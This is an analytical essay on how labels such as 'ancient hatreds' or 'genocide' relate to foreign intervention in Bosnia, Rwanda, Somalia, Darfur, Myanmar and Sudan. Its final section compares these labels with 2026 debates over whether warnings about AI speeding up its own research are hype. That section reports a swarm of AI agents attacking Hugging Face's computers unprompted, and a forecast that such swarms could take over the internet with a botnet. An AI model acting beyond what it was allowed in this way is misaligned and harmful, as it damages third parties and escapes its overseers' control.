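According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of their 2018 article, Sarah Kreps and Sarah Maxey found that Americans supported humanitarian interventions more than security ones, mainly because they felt that the United States had a moral duty to protect civilians. This is probably another reason that blame matters, since people who believe both sides are equally guilty might feel less of this duty, although Kreps and Maxey did not test that.

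Some respondents care more about who the victims are than about how badly they are suffering. Hanania and Trager (2020), in *The prejudice first model and foreign policy values*, found that American conservatives were more willing to intervene when Muslims were killing Christians than when Christians were killing Muslims, while liberals had no religious preference. Liberals were more willing to help black people persecuted by whites, while conservatives had no racial preference. The severity of the persecution made relatively little difference to either group. Daßler, Zangl and van Meegdenburg (2024), in *Is there a religious bias?*, found a religious bias even among German university students, whom they had thought unlikely to have one.

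These results support the suggestion that a third factor could explain both the description and the inaction. People who care less about a group may be less willing to protect it and less curious about who is killing it. But the experiments do not closely match the cases of the 1990s. Most victims in Bosnia were Muslims and most perpetrators came from a Christian people, so Hanania and Trager's results would predict reluctance among conservatives in particular. Yet Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, led the campaign to lift the arms embargo on Bosnia's mainly Muslim government. In Rwanda, both killers and victims were black, a case the experiment on race did not cover.

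There is also some evidence against a simple double standard. In *We Only Care What You Do, Not Who You Are*, Xu, Chewning and Wang (2025) re-examined whether the public judges human rights abuses differently depending on which government commits them. Their title indicates that they think the abuse matters more than who commits it. Whether people prefer some victims to others is a separate question, so both findings could be right.

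### Explaining a war as ethnic

*Sectarian Framing in the Syrian Civil War*, by Corstange and York, is the closest test of an ethnic explanation against its rivals, though it surveyed refugees rather than foreigners deciding whether to enter a war. In May and June 2015, interviewers told some of the 2,000 Syrian refugees surveyed in Lebanon that many people described the war as a conflict between Sunnis and Alawis, President Bashar al-Assad's Muslim sect. Others heard that it was about democracy and dictatorship, religion and secularism, or foreign forces fighting on Syrian soil. Some heard the sectarian explanation alongside one of the others, and a control group heard no explanation.

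When the refugees heard only the sectarian explanation, government supporters rated sectarian differences about 0.4 standard deviations higher as a cause of the fighting. Opposition supporters did not clearly change their views. The effect on government supporters disappeared when they also heard about secularism or foreign forces, and fell by about a quarter when they also heard about democracy. On their own, the other three explanations had almost no effect on anyone.

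So an ethnic explanation can be unusually persuasive, but often only when people hear no other. British newspapers gave readers competing explanations of the war in Bosnia, but in the first weeks of the Rwandan genocide most readers had few explanations besides tribal violence and civil war. If foreigners react as Assad's supporters did, the ancient-hatreds description would have misled the public more about Rwanda than about Bosnia. But the refugees knew the war at first hand and had taken sides, so people with no previous opinion might respond more strongly or not care.

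Calling a conflict ethnic also does not specify what kind of ethnic conflict it is. *Ethnicities and conflict* reports an experiment in Jos, a Nigerian city divided by both religion and tribe, in which people interpreted the causes of local violence differently depending on whether they read about it in religious or tribal terms. They saw religion as both the main cause and the main solution. This is good evidence that an explanation can affect which remedy people prefer, although the researchers did not ask about foreign troops.

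Mattias Agerberg and Anne-Kathrin Kreft asked people in the United States, Britain and Sweden about intervening in conflicts. Support for intervention was higher when sexual violence was widespread than when the conflict was marked by other kinds of violence. The experiment varied the kind of violence but not the explanation for it, so it cannot show whether support changes when violence is described as ancient hatreds rather than organised killing.

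Labels that assign blame may matter less than what people already know. Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024), in *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, studied the 1921 attack by white residents of Tulsa, Oklahoma, on the city's black population. They gave 306 people in Oklahoma and Britain the same 827-word account, with the attack called either a "riot", a "massacre" or an "event". "Riot" suggests that both sides were at fault, much as "civil war" can. The label alone had no significant effect on whom people blamed. On a seven-point scale, people who already knew about the attack blamed black Tulsans 0.64 points less than the others did, and white Tulsans 0.61 points more.

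Durham and colleagues could not randomly assign prior knowledge, and most of those who had it were students in Oklahoma, so something else about them may explain part of the gap. The label's effect seemed to depend on prior knowledge, but not in a consistent direction. Among people who had never heard of the attack, "massacre" was associated with slightly more blame for the black victims, the opposite of what the researchers expected, though this may well be due to chance.

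### The missing experiment

To test the ancient-hatreds description properly, a researcher would give everyone the same facts about a massacre and vary only a short explanation.

| Explanation added to the facts | What believers in the four-step reasoning would expect |
|---|---|
| None | A baseline for comparison |
| "This is the latest outbreak of an old enmity between two peoples" | The lowest estimate of success, blame for everyone, and most support for staying out |
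| "Two armed sides are fighting for control of the country" | Shared blame and most support for mediation |
| "The authorities planned these attacks on civilians and are directing them" | The highest estimate of success, blame for the organisers, and most support for force |

It is hard to vary the description of a massacre while holding the facts constant, because whether the killing was organised is itself a fact. If all participants read that the killers arrive at eight each morning with a local official, those who are also told that ancient hatreds caused the violence can see evidence against that explanation. If the text omits this detail, participants who are told that the killing was organised learn something new, and that might be what changes their opinion. Researchers should therefore run both versions. Participants in the first are in a similar position to an official with good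 embassy reports, and those in the second to a newspaper reader in the first week of the violence.

Respondents would say how likely they thought intervention was to succeed, what it would cost, who was to blame, and whether they supported mediation, aid, air strikes or troops to guard civilians. The survey should ask about each form of intervention separately because the descriptions imply different remedies. Some respondents should read two rival explanations together, as some of the Syrian refugees heard them. The fictional country could also be in Africa for some readers and in the Balkans for others, to test whether the explanation has a stronger effect where it matches a stereotype.

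The experiment could also test whether the ancient-hatreds sentence lowers support by making people expect failure. Half of those who read each explanation would also read that military planners put the chance of success at 60 per cent. If the sentence works mainly by lowering expectations, it should have much less effect on people who see this estimate and believe it. If it still lowers their support, the reason is probably blame or distance.

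If the true difference between the ancient-hatreds and organised-killing groups is 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect Mazepus and colleagues found for odds of success, the researcher would need about 525 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing whether the planners' estimate removes the difference altogether would require about 1,050 people in each of four groups, or 4,200 in total, because the researcher would be comparing two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a partial reduction would require many more.

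Participants who skip the text cannot respond to it, so inattention would make any effect look smaller. *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) illustrates this with a well-known experiment in which people were more willing to allow a Ku Klux Klan rally after reading about free speech than after reading about public safety. The statistical method it proposes needs at least three good attention checks. Dropping everyone who fails a check given after the text would be risky, because the text itself may affect who keeps reading.

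The survey could also do harm. *Breaking Bad* reports that asking Americans for their preferences about war crimes worsened their understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. The researchers should therefore tell respondents afterwards that the country was invented and explain what the law requires.

### Officials as subjects

Even a clear result among the public would be only indirect evidence of how governments respond. Mazepus and colleagues cite experiments in which politicians tended to align their choices with public opinion, so a description that changed voters' views could also affect ministers' decisions. But Clinton's advisers and the Security Council mostly decided without consulting voters, and many of them had confidential reports. If knowledge matters as much as it seemed to in the case of Tulsa, the description might have less effect on them.

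Rousseau and colleagues remarked that senators and assistant secretaries rarely volunteer for experiments. A researcher could more easily recruit retired diplomats, military officers at staff colleges and legislators' foreign policy aides. With 100 of them in each of two groups, she would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.46 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of better odds on the Dutch public. She could collect more data from each participant by asking about ten invented conflicts, as Dill and colleagues did with Esor. But participants who read about ancient hatreds in one case and planned killing in the next may guess what she is testing.

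She should also run the experiment in reverse, to test Kaplan's suspicion that politicians use the ancient-hatreds description when they have already decided not to act. All the officials would read the same facts about a massacre. Half would learn that five of their country's soldiers would probably die in an intervention, and half that five hundred would. They would then choose one of the three explanations for their minister to use in a speech. If the officials who expect heavy losses choose ancient hatreds more often, their reluctance must be affecting how they describe the violence, because nothing else about the case differs.

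## Comparing conflicts that were described differently

Nobody has run such an experiment on officials, so the nearest substitute is to compare real conflicts. If describing violence as organised killing makes governments act, they should use force more often in conflicts they describe that way than in ones they call civil wars or clan feuds. In five well-known conflicts since 1992, they did not. For example, the United States sent troops to Somalia, where it saw a clan war, but sent none to Darfur, where it declared a genocide.

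| Conflict | Description abroad | Response | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia, 1992 | Clan war and anarchy, with a famine | American troops land to protect food deliveries | Officials expected few casualties |
| Kosovo, 1999 | A Serbian campaign against Albanian civilians | NATO bombs Serbia for 78 days but does not invade | NATO had already made threats, and had troops nearby |
| Darfur, 2004 | Genocide, according to the United States, but not the UN's inquiry | Aid, African Union monitors and a referral to an international court | The United States was fighting in Iraq and wanted Sudan's help on other matters |
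| Myanmar, 2017 | "Ethnic cleansing" and "intercommunal violence" | Aid to refugees, sanctions on commanders, court cases | China protected Myanmar at the Security Council |
| Sudan, since 2023 | A war between two generals, and genocide by one side | Sanctions and truce talks | American partners support opposite sides |

### Somalia, and Bosnia in the same month

Somalia's dictator, Mohammed Siad Barre, fled in January 1991, and the clans that had united against him began to fight each other. War and drought caused a famine that killed some 300,000 people, according to Graybill's *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It* (2004). In January 1992, an American television programme introduced Somalia as a country in the middle of a civil war and perhaps "the most dangerous spot in the world".

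For months President Bush's administration opposed sending a UN force to Somalia before there was a ceasefire, the same condition that diplomats later set in Rwanda. In July 1992 the American ambassador to Kenya sent a cable about the famine. Bush saw it and wrote on it that it was "very, very upsetting". Senators from both parties also pressed him to act. He approved an airlift in August, but much of the food never reached the hungry, and on 26 November he announced that he would send ground troops. Graybill attributes the decision to a consensus in Washington that the mission was feasible and low-risk.

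The first American troops landed in Somalia on 9 December 1992. A week later Lawrence Eagleburger, Bush's secretary of state, named the Serb leaders who should answer for crimes in Bosnia, where Bush still refused to use force. This is a better comparison than most because the president, his advisers and the month were the same. They sent soldiers to Somalia, where they blamed warring clans, but not to Bosnia, where they could name the organisers. How difficult they expected each intervention to be explains their decisions much better than how they described each conflict.

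Somalia is an imperfect test, though, because Americans saw the famine as the problem to solve. Soldiers could guard food lorries without reconciling the clans, so someone who believed in clan hatreds could still expect the mission to succeed. That changed in June 1993, when the UN force began hunting the faction leader Mohammed Farah Aidid after an attack on Pakistani peacekeepers. That October, four days after the battle in Mogadishu began, Clinton announced that all American troops would leave.

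News stories about "traditional clan hatreds" followed, and Graybill thinks they reinforced the decision by encouraging Americans to see Somalis as people they could abandon. The clans had already been fighting when the troops arrived. The difference was that Americans were now dying for a goal that Clinton had never properly explained to Congress or the public.

Excluding coverage of the December landing in Somalia, the American networks covered the slaughter in Rwanda in April and May 1994 more heavily than they had covered Somalia in 1992. Graybill had expected to find that television made the difference between the two cases.

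### Kosovo in 1999

Kosovo best fits the theory. It was a mostly Albanian province of Serbia. During 1998 Serbian forces fought the Kosovo Liberation Army, an Albanian guerrilla group, and drove many villagers from their homes. In January 1999 they killed about 45 Albanians in the village of Račak, and the American head of the international monitors publicly blamed them the next day. Peace talks failed, and NATO bombed Serbia from 24 March to 10 June without the Security Council's permission.

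Western leaders described the violence in Kosovo as a campaign by Slobodan Milošević's government against civilians. But they had described Bosnia that way, on and off, for three years before NATO's sustained bombing there. The scale of the killing does not explain why they moved faster in Kosovo, where about 2,000 people had died before the bombing, a small fraction of the toll in Bosnia.

Several other things had changed since 1992. NATO had threatened Milošević in October 1998 and would have looked weak if it had done nothing. It had peacekeepers in Bosnia, and its members feared that refugees would destabilise Macedonia and Albania. Many officials believed bombing had worked in 1995, and some were ashamed of Srebrenica. NATO also chose a method that put few of its own people at risk, and Clinton said on the first night of bombing that he did not intend to send troops to fight a war in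 Kosovo.

In the same address, Clinton listed "ancient grievances" and a dictator in Serbia among the ingredients for a major war. He ordered an attack even though he talked about old enmities, as he had over Bosnia in 1995.

Serbian forces drove some 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, most of them after the bombing began. These later expulsions cannot explain the decision to bomb, though they probably helped maintain support for it.

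### Darfur and the word "genocide"

American officials avoided the word "genocide" over Rwanda partly because they thought it might oblige them to act. Ten years later they used it over Darfur, a region of western Sudan, but said that doing so did not oblige them to take any new action.

Rebels in Darfur attacked an airport in April 2003, and Sudan's government armed a mainly Arab militia, the Janjaweed, to suppress the rebellion. Gifkins's *Naming and Framing* describes a pattern in which aircraft bombed villages before militiamen arrived to kill, rape, loot and contaminate the wells with corpses. The best estimate is that the conflict caused almost 300,000 extra deaths by the end of 2008, more than four-fifths of them from disease.

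The government had used this method before. In *Reflections on the Difficulties of Defining Darfur's Crisis as Genocide* (2007), Alex de Waal, a British specialist on Sudan, traces it to 1985, when the authorities decided that fighting southern rebels with the regular army was too expensive and unpopular. Military intelligence armed two Arab tribes and encouraged them to raid the Dinka, a people it suspected of supporting the rebels. The raiders were not paid but kept whatever they took, including women and children. Their orders were vague and nobody asked them for reports. To a distant observer this could easily have looked like a tribal feud, although the government was organising it.

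Foreigners paid little attention to Darfur while the killing was at its worst, from mid-2003 to early 2004. In December 2003 a senior UN official, Jan Egeland, called Darfur one of the world's worst humanitarian crises, with little effect. On 19 March 2004 his subordinate Mukesh Kapila compared it to the Rwandan genocide, two weeks before that genocide's tenth anniversary. Gifkins found fewer than 500 news articles worldwide with "Darfur" in the headline in the year before Kapila's statement, and almost 10,000 in the year after. The anniversary and the growing flow of information would have increased coverage anyway, but the comparison with Rwanda gave editors a reason to cover Darfur that month.

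The US Congress declared the killing in Darfur genocide on 22 July 2004. The number of British articles that mentioned both "Darfur" and "genocide" rose from 14 in June to 53 in July. This fits Hammond's point that the British press took up the word after American politicians did, but the monthly totals do not show how many of the July articles appeared before the vote.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, reached the same conclusion on 9 September, after investigators had interviewed refugees in Chad. His lawyers had told him he could argue the case either way. He then told senators that "no new action is dictated by this determination".

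The African Union and the European Union both rejected the label "genocide". Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, who chaired the African Union, said he would need to see a government's definite plan "to wipe out a particular group of people", according to SAIIA's *A Crisis in Search of a Label*. The African Union still sent soldiers, including Nigerians, to monitor a ceasefire in Darfur. They were too few and too poorly equipped to protect many civilians, but the governments that sent them put their troops at risk, which the government that used the word "genocide" did not do.

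A UN commission of inquiry also concluded, in January 2005, that the Sudanese government had not shown the intent that genocide requires. It found crimes against humanity that might be "no less serious and heinous", and recommended sending the case to the International Criminal Court. The Security Council did so in March, which means outsiders took their strongest legal measure after the commission had rejected the genocide label.

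The United States had several reasons to stay out of Darfur. It was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. It had also spent years promoting a peace agreement between Sudan's government and southern rebels, and diplomats put those talks ahead of Darfur. The CIA was working with Sudanese intelligence, and Amandla's *'Save Darfur'* treats that cooperation as a victory for old-fashioned realists in Washington.

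An invasion would also have been hard. In August 2006 the Security Council authorised 17,300 UN troops for Darfur, but Sudan refused to admit them and had promised to make the region "a graveyard" for foreign soldiers. De Waal points out that planners had sized the force to police a peace agreement. He had no doubt that the killing was organised, but he thought that protecting civilians against the government's wishes would have needed a bigger force and would probably have failed. A joint UN and African Union force eventually went in with Sudan's consent.

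The word did help to create the largest American campaign on an African issue since the one against apartheid. According to Gifkins, Darfur received far more American aid than the Democratic Republic of Congo, where more people were dying, and it was the subject of almost a tenth of the Security Council's resolutions in 2006. Some of this attention had other causes, since American Christian groups had been campaigning about southern Sudan for years. Most of it also came too late. By 2005 the death rate in Darfur had fallen to about its prewar level, partly because of aid, while activists were still saying that things were getting worse.

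### What de Waal and Mamdani objected to

De Waal thought that people were using the genocide label because they wanted to intervene. In *Victims of genocide, 2005*, he asked whether the American finding was accurate or a cynical addition to the country's "armoury". His view fits many campaigners, who hoped the word would bring American troops. It fits Powell less well, since he used the word and ruled out any new action in the same testimony.

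De Waal accepted that Darfur met the Genocide Convention's broad definition of genocide, but he also called it "a typical north-east African civil war" in *Darfur and the failure of the responsibility to protect* (2007). He saw no contradiction, because at least five earlier government campaigns in Sudan's civil wars met the definition equally well. In all of them the government was trying to subdue a group it suspected of helping rebels, and members of that group could often live safely in Sudanese cities.

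De Waal's practical objection was that outsiders who call a government genocidal find it hard to argue for a compromise with it, even though negotiation had ended the earlier campaigns. He had seen this in the Nuba Mountains, in central Sudan, where he and his colleagues used the word "genocide" in the 1990s. Rapes and killings of civilians fell after they drew attention to the area. But when Nuba leaders suggested making peace with their Arab neighbours, some of the foreigners who had since taken up the Nuba cause accused the leaders of working for the government. De Waal thinks this helped to silence them, and that the Nuba got a poor deal in the 2005 peace agreement as a result.

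In *The Politics of Naming*, the Ugandan political scientist Mahmood Mamdani compared Darfur with Iraq, where roughly as many civilians had died over three years, most of them also killed by paramilitaries linked to the official army. Americans called the violence in Iraq insurgency and counter-insurgency, but they called the violence in Darfur genocide. Mamdani argued that the genocide label turned a political conflict with a history into a moral tale in which Arabs killed Africans.

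His comparison is good evidence that politics affects the labels people choose, since Americans had an obvious reason not to call a war in a country they occupied genocide. It does not show that the label was wrong for Darfur, because very different campaigns can produce similar death tolls. But he was right that a description of organised killing can carry an ethnic stereotype. *When Frames Collide* notes that American newspapers campaigning over Darfur wrote of genocide while also suggesting that conflict arose naturally from racial differences between Arabs and Africans.

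### Myanmar in 2017

In August 2017, militants from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, attacked police posts in western Myanmar. The army responded by burning villages and killing Rohingya civilians, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. Newsweek called this genocide and quoted a UN official who described it as a "textbook case of ethnic cleansing". The Washington Post described it as "intercommunal violence" in a region where people often fought over religion and ethnicity. *When Frames Collide* cites the two reports as evidence that the competing descriptions from the 1990s were still in use.

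The American government chose the term "ethnic cleansing" that November. It imposed sanctions on a general and gave money for the refugees, but no government seriously considered using force. China was ready to block strong measures in the Security Council, and many Western officials worried that treating the army harshly would endanger Aung San Suu Kyi's elected civilian government, which shared power with the army.

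The United States did not declare the 2017 killings of Rohingya in Myanmar genocide until March 2022. UN investigators had called for genocide prosecutions in 2018, so little about the killings was new by then. But the army had overthrown Aung San Suu Kyi in 2021, and the Americans no longer had a civilian partner to protect. The delay may have had other causes, including a change of president, but it suggests that officials find it easier to call killings genocide when doing so is less likely to harm diplomatic relationships.

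### Sudan since 2023

On 15 April 2023 Sudan's army, under Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, or RSF, a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, commands the RSF. Many outsiders described the war as two generals fighting for power, which was true in Khartoum, the capital. In Darfur the RSF and its allies were also killing people from non-Arab groups, beginning with the Masalit.

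Governments heard about this early. Nathaniel Raymond runs a laboratory at Yale University that studies satellite images for signs of atrocities. Raymond (2026) recounts in *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee that he told members of the Security Council in July 2023 that the RSF would probably attack El Fasher, a city in North Darfur where many Fur and Zaghawa people had taken refuge. He proposed moving a brigade of UN peacekeepers from neighbouring South Sudan before the roads dried enough for RSF trucks to use them, and admitted that the Council was unlikely to agree. His team later briefed British officials more than two dozen times. Raymond is defending his own warnings, but the Foreign Office could easily contradict his account of those briefings if it were false.

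On 7 January 2025 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, determined that the RSF and allied militias had committed genocide in Darfur. The United States imposed sanctions on Hemedti and on companies linked to the RSF, and nine days later on Burhan. Blinken had less than two weeks left in office. Like Eagleburger in December 1992, he accused the organisers when his successor would have to decide what to do next.

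The siege of El Fasher continued for more than nine months after his announcement. The RSF built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around the city, which trapped people inside while food ran out. It captured the city on 26 and 27 October 2025. The UN's human rights office counted at least 6,000 killings in the first days. Raymond's laboratory thinks as many as 60,000 people may have died over two months. An exact count may never be possible because the RSF burned and buried so many bodies.

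The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) interviewed 320 witnesses and victims from the area. They said that commanders gave orders to kill and that captors set ransoms by ethnic group, highest for the Zaghawa, then the Fur and the Masalit. RSF fighters spared women who looked Arab. The mission concluded that an intent to destroy the Zaghawa and Fur was the only reasonable explanation. It also classified the wider war as an internal armed conflict, so, as in Rwanda, "civil war" was accurate but left out much of the killing. In July 2026 the mission found that the campaign amounted to genocide, according to ICTJ's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF* (2026). No court has yet ruled on El Fasher.

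The army has its own reasons for stressing the RSF's guilt. allAfrica's *UN Human Rights Council Urged to Widen Sudan Arms Embargo* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the mission said both sides might have committed war crimes, and that Sudan's government objected to any treatment of them as equivalent. The government could be right that the RSF is worse and could still be trying to draw attention away from its own crimes.

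Foreign governments have intervened in Sudan, but mostly to help one side or the other. Egypt and Saudi Arabia support the army. UN investigators and American legislators have accused the United Arab Emirates of helping to arm the RSF, which it denies. In 2025 these three countries and the United States formed a group, the Quad, to end the war. That September they proposed a three-month truce for aid, then a permanent ceasefire. The RSF accepted, but Burhan refused two months later and accused the group of favouring the Emirates, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Welcomes UAE Exit From Group Seeking to End Country's Civil War* (2026).

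The finding of genocide did not change this approach. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) called in February for a mission to protect civilians and an arms embargo on the whole country, where the existing one covers only Darfur. Amnesty International was still asking for a protection force in July, in allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026). By then the RSF was closing in on another city, El Obeid. In September the White House took a firmer line with both generals, as reported by Watkins (2026), in *What is behind Washington's changing diplomatic tactics in Sudan's civil war?*

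On 2 December 2026 the United Arab Emirates left the Quad, the Sudan peace group. *UAE pulls out of Sudan peace group as efforts to end war falter* (Ramadan and Choukeir, 2026) puts the death toll of the "civil war" in the hundreds of thousands. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said getting other countries to use their influence had been "very frustrating", and that his immediate goal was still a 90-day truce.

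### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to measure the effect of a description. Suppose governments had used force in exactly two of the five, and had described only those two as organised killing. There are ten ways to choose two cases from five, so a perfect match would still happen by chance one time in ten.

The cases are also famous, often because people argued about what to call them. A fairer sample would include campaigns that few outsiders described at all. De Waal mentions one in Somalia, where Siad Barre's government destroyed much of the north-west in 1988. No foreign troops came, although an identifiable authority had organised the killing. Foreign troops did come four years later, in response to a famine during a clan war.

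Conflicts that were described differently also differed in allies, distance, military risk and the victims' political connections. Comparisons that hold some of these factors constant deserve more weight. Examples are the Bush administration's treatment of Somalia and Bosnia in December 1992, and the responses to Darfur from governments that did and did not call it genocide. In both comparisons, the stronger accusation did not come with greater use of force.

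A version of the third causal reading best fits the pattern: interests and the expected burdens of intervening determine policy, and the description has little effect. On this reading, officials may change how they describe a war without changing what they do, as the United States did over Darfur in 2004 and again in 2025. The second reading, that officials who are reluctant to act choose a description to match, fits the talk of clan hatreds after the battle in Mogadishu, and perhaps the long delay over Myanmar. But it doesn't easily explain why Powell, who was unwilling to intervene, chose "genocide", the word that most strongly calls for action.

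Only a weaker version of the first reading, that the description causes inaction, is still plausible. Calling Darfur genocide probably brought it more aid and attention. Avoiding ancient hatreds as an explanation may also be necessary but not sufficient for some interventions, and five cases are too few to rule that out.

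## Warnings of AI acceleration described as hype or ordinary competition

In the autumn of 2026, people inside and outside the AI industry warned that AI progress was speeding up because AI systems were doing more of the research. Some critics called the warnings hype, exaggeration that helps companies sell products and shares. Others saw ordinary competition among the companies and with China. Either description can make it seem sensible to leave the companies alone, much as talk of ancient hatreds made it seem sensible to stay out of Bosnia.

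The comparison applies only to the reasoning. The AI warnings and the replies to them do not depend on what happened in Bosnia or Rwanda, and the harm is of a different kind. By August 1992, Serb forces had killed thousands of people in Bosnia, and foreign reporters were getting into the camps. The catastrophe in the AI warnings is a forecast that informed people disagree about, and those who dismiss it may turn out to be right.

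### The warnings

The best-known warning came in mid-September from Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and thought it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

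His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, a rival company, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The damage was small. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

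He proposed that companies slow down enough for safety work to keep up, not that they stop. His plan had three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

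The evidence that changed most minds came from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got this figure by comparing how fast scores rose before and after October 2025 on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number.

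| Way of estimating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though probably a smaller share in late 2025. It was confident that the company had not simply been using more computing power for training.

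In early November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, it warned investors in its registration document that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works for METR but was not on the team that wrote its report, thought after reading the report that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the report, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed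 from current models.

On the same day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its AI forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI and keep the best researchers in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

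They had published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. A fuller model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's finding. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. A sceptic could reasonably distrust the model after such a bad forecast, although the forecast had underestimated acceleration.

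### From faster progress to faster researchers

Lifland and colleagues took METR's report to imply that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its old rate. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80 per cent of that is about 0.7. Adding this to the original 1 gives 1.7.

Cotra went further and estimated how much AI must be helping each researcher. Her reasoning runs as follows:

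- A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. For progress to double overall, methods might have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast.
- Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to get through 4 to 9 times as much work to make discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast.
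- They also use up the easy discoveries sooner, so they need still more help to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore settled on about 10 times, and stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Anthropic's employees had informally put the figure at about 12. This agreement adds less support than it seems to, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR itself raised this objection in May, when it reviewed a February company report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and too loosely worded to be much use, and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The estimate also assumes, for convenience, that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments matter more, researchers would need even more help to explain a doubling, and a reader might doubt the doubling instead.

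### The case that it is hype

An AI company that warns that its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to investors, who are paying for the prospect of systems that can do almost anything. In January 2026 Amodei published an essay about the dangers of what he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz described it as a threat assessment that "also reads as a positioning statement".

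The timing of the September essay raises the same suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was then preparing its share sale, had managed two profitable quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. It was also winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A general slowdown tends to benefit the leader, and Amodei wrote that companies could coordinate "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

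The AI industry has issued warnings before that now look overdone. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released the model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Companies kept training them, and the disaster some signatories feared did not follow. Amodei now thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He may be right, but people who have heard several such warnings can reasonably ask why this one is different.

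Outsiders also cannot check the best evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. It said the details could help other developers go faster. That explanation is plausible, but a company with little to hide could give the same one.

People with very different politics and aims make the hype argument. Richard Seymour has made it in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, and President Trump called the fears a hoax in September 2026. Trump's version supports leaving the companies alone. The scholar Ben Green, in an October 2026 paper on what hype does for the industry, argues for resisting it. If talk of superhuman machines helps a few firms gain money and power, recognizing it as hype is a reason to restrain them.

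Karpf takes a similar position. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He thinks people should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

### The case that it is ordinary competition

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has made the most prominent case for developing AI quickly. In November 2025 he said it was vital that America win "by racing ahead" and attracting the world's software developers, because China was only "nanoseconds behind". He has also argued that frightening people about AI discourages the investment that would make it safer. New technologies often become safer as engineers work on them, and a country that slowed down might come to rely on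 less careful foreign models.

Some critics describe calls for caution as a competitive move. In June 2025 Huang accused Amodei of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. That October David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By regulatory capture he meant getting rules written that suit an established firm. A rule requiring every developer to house a team of outside evaluators would take up a much larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. Amodei mentions that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

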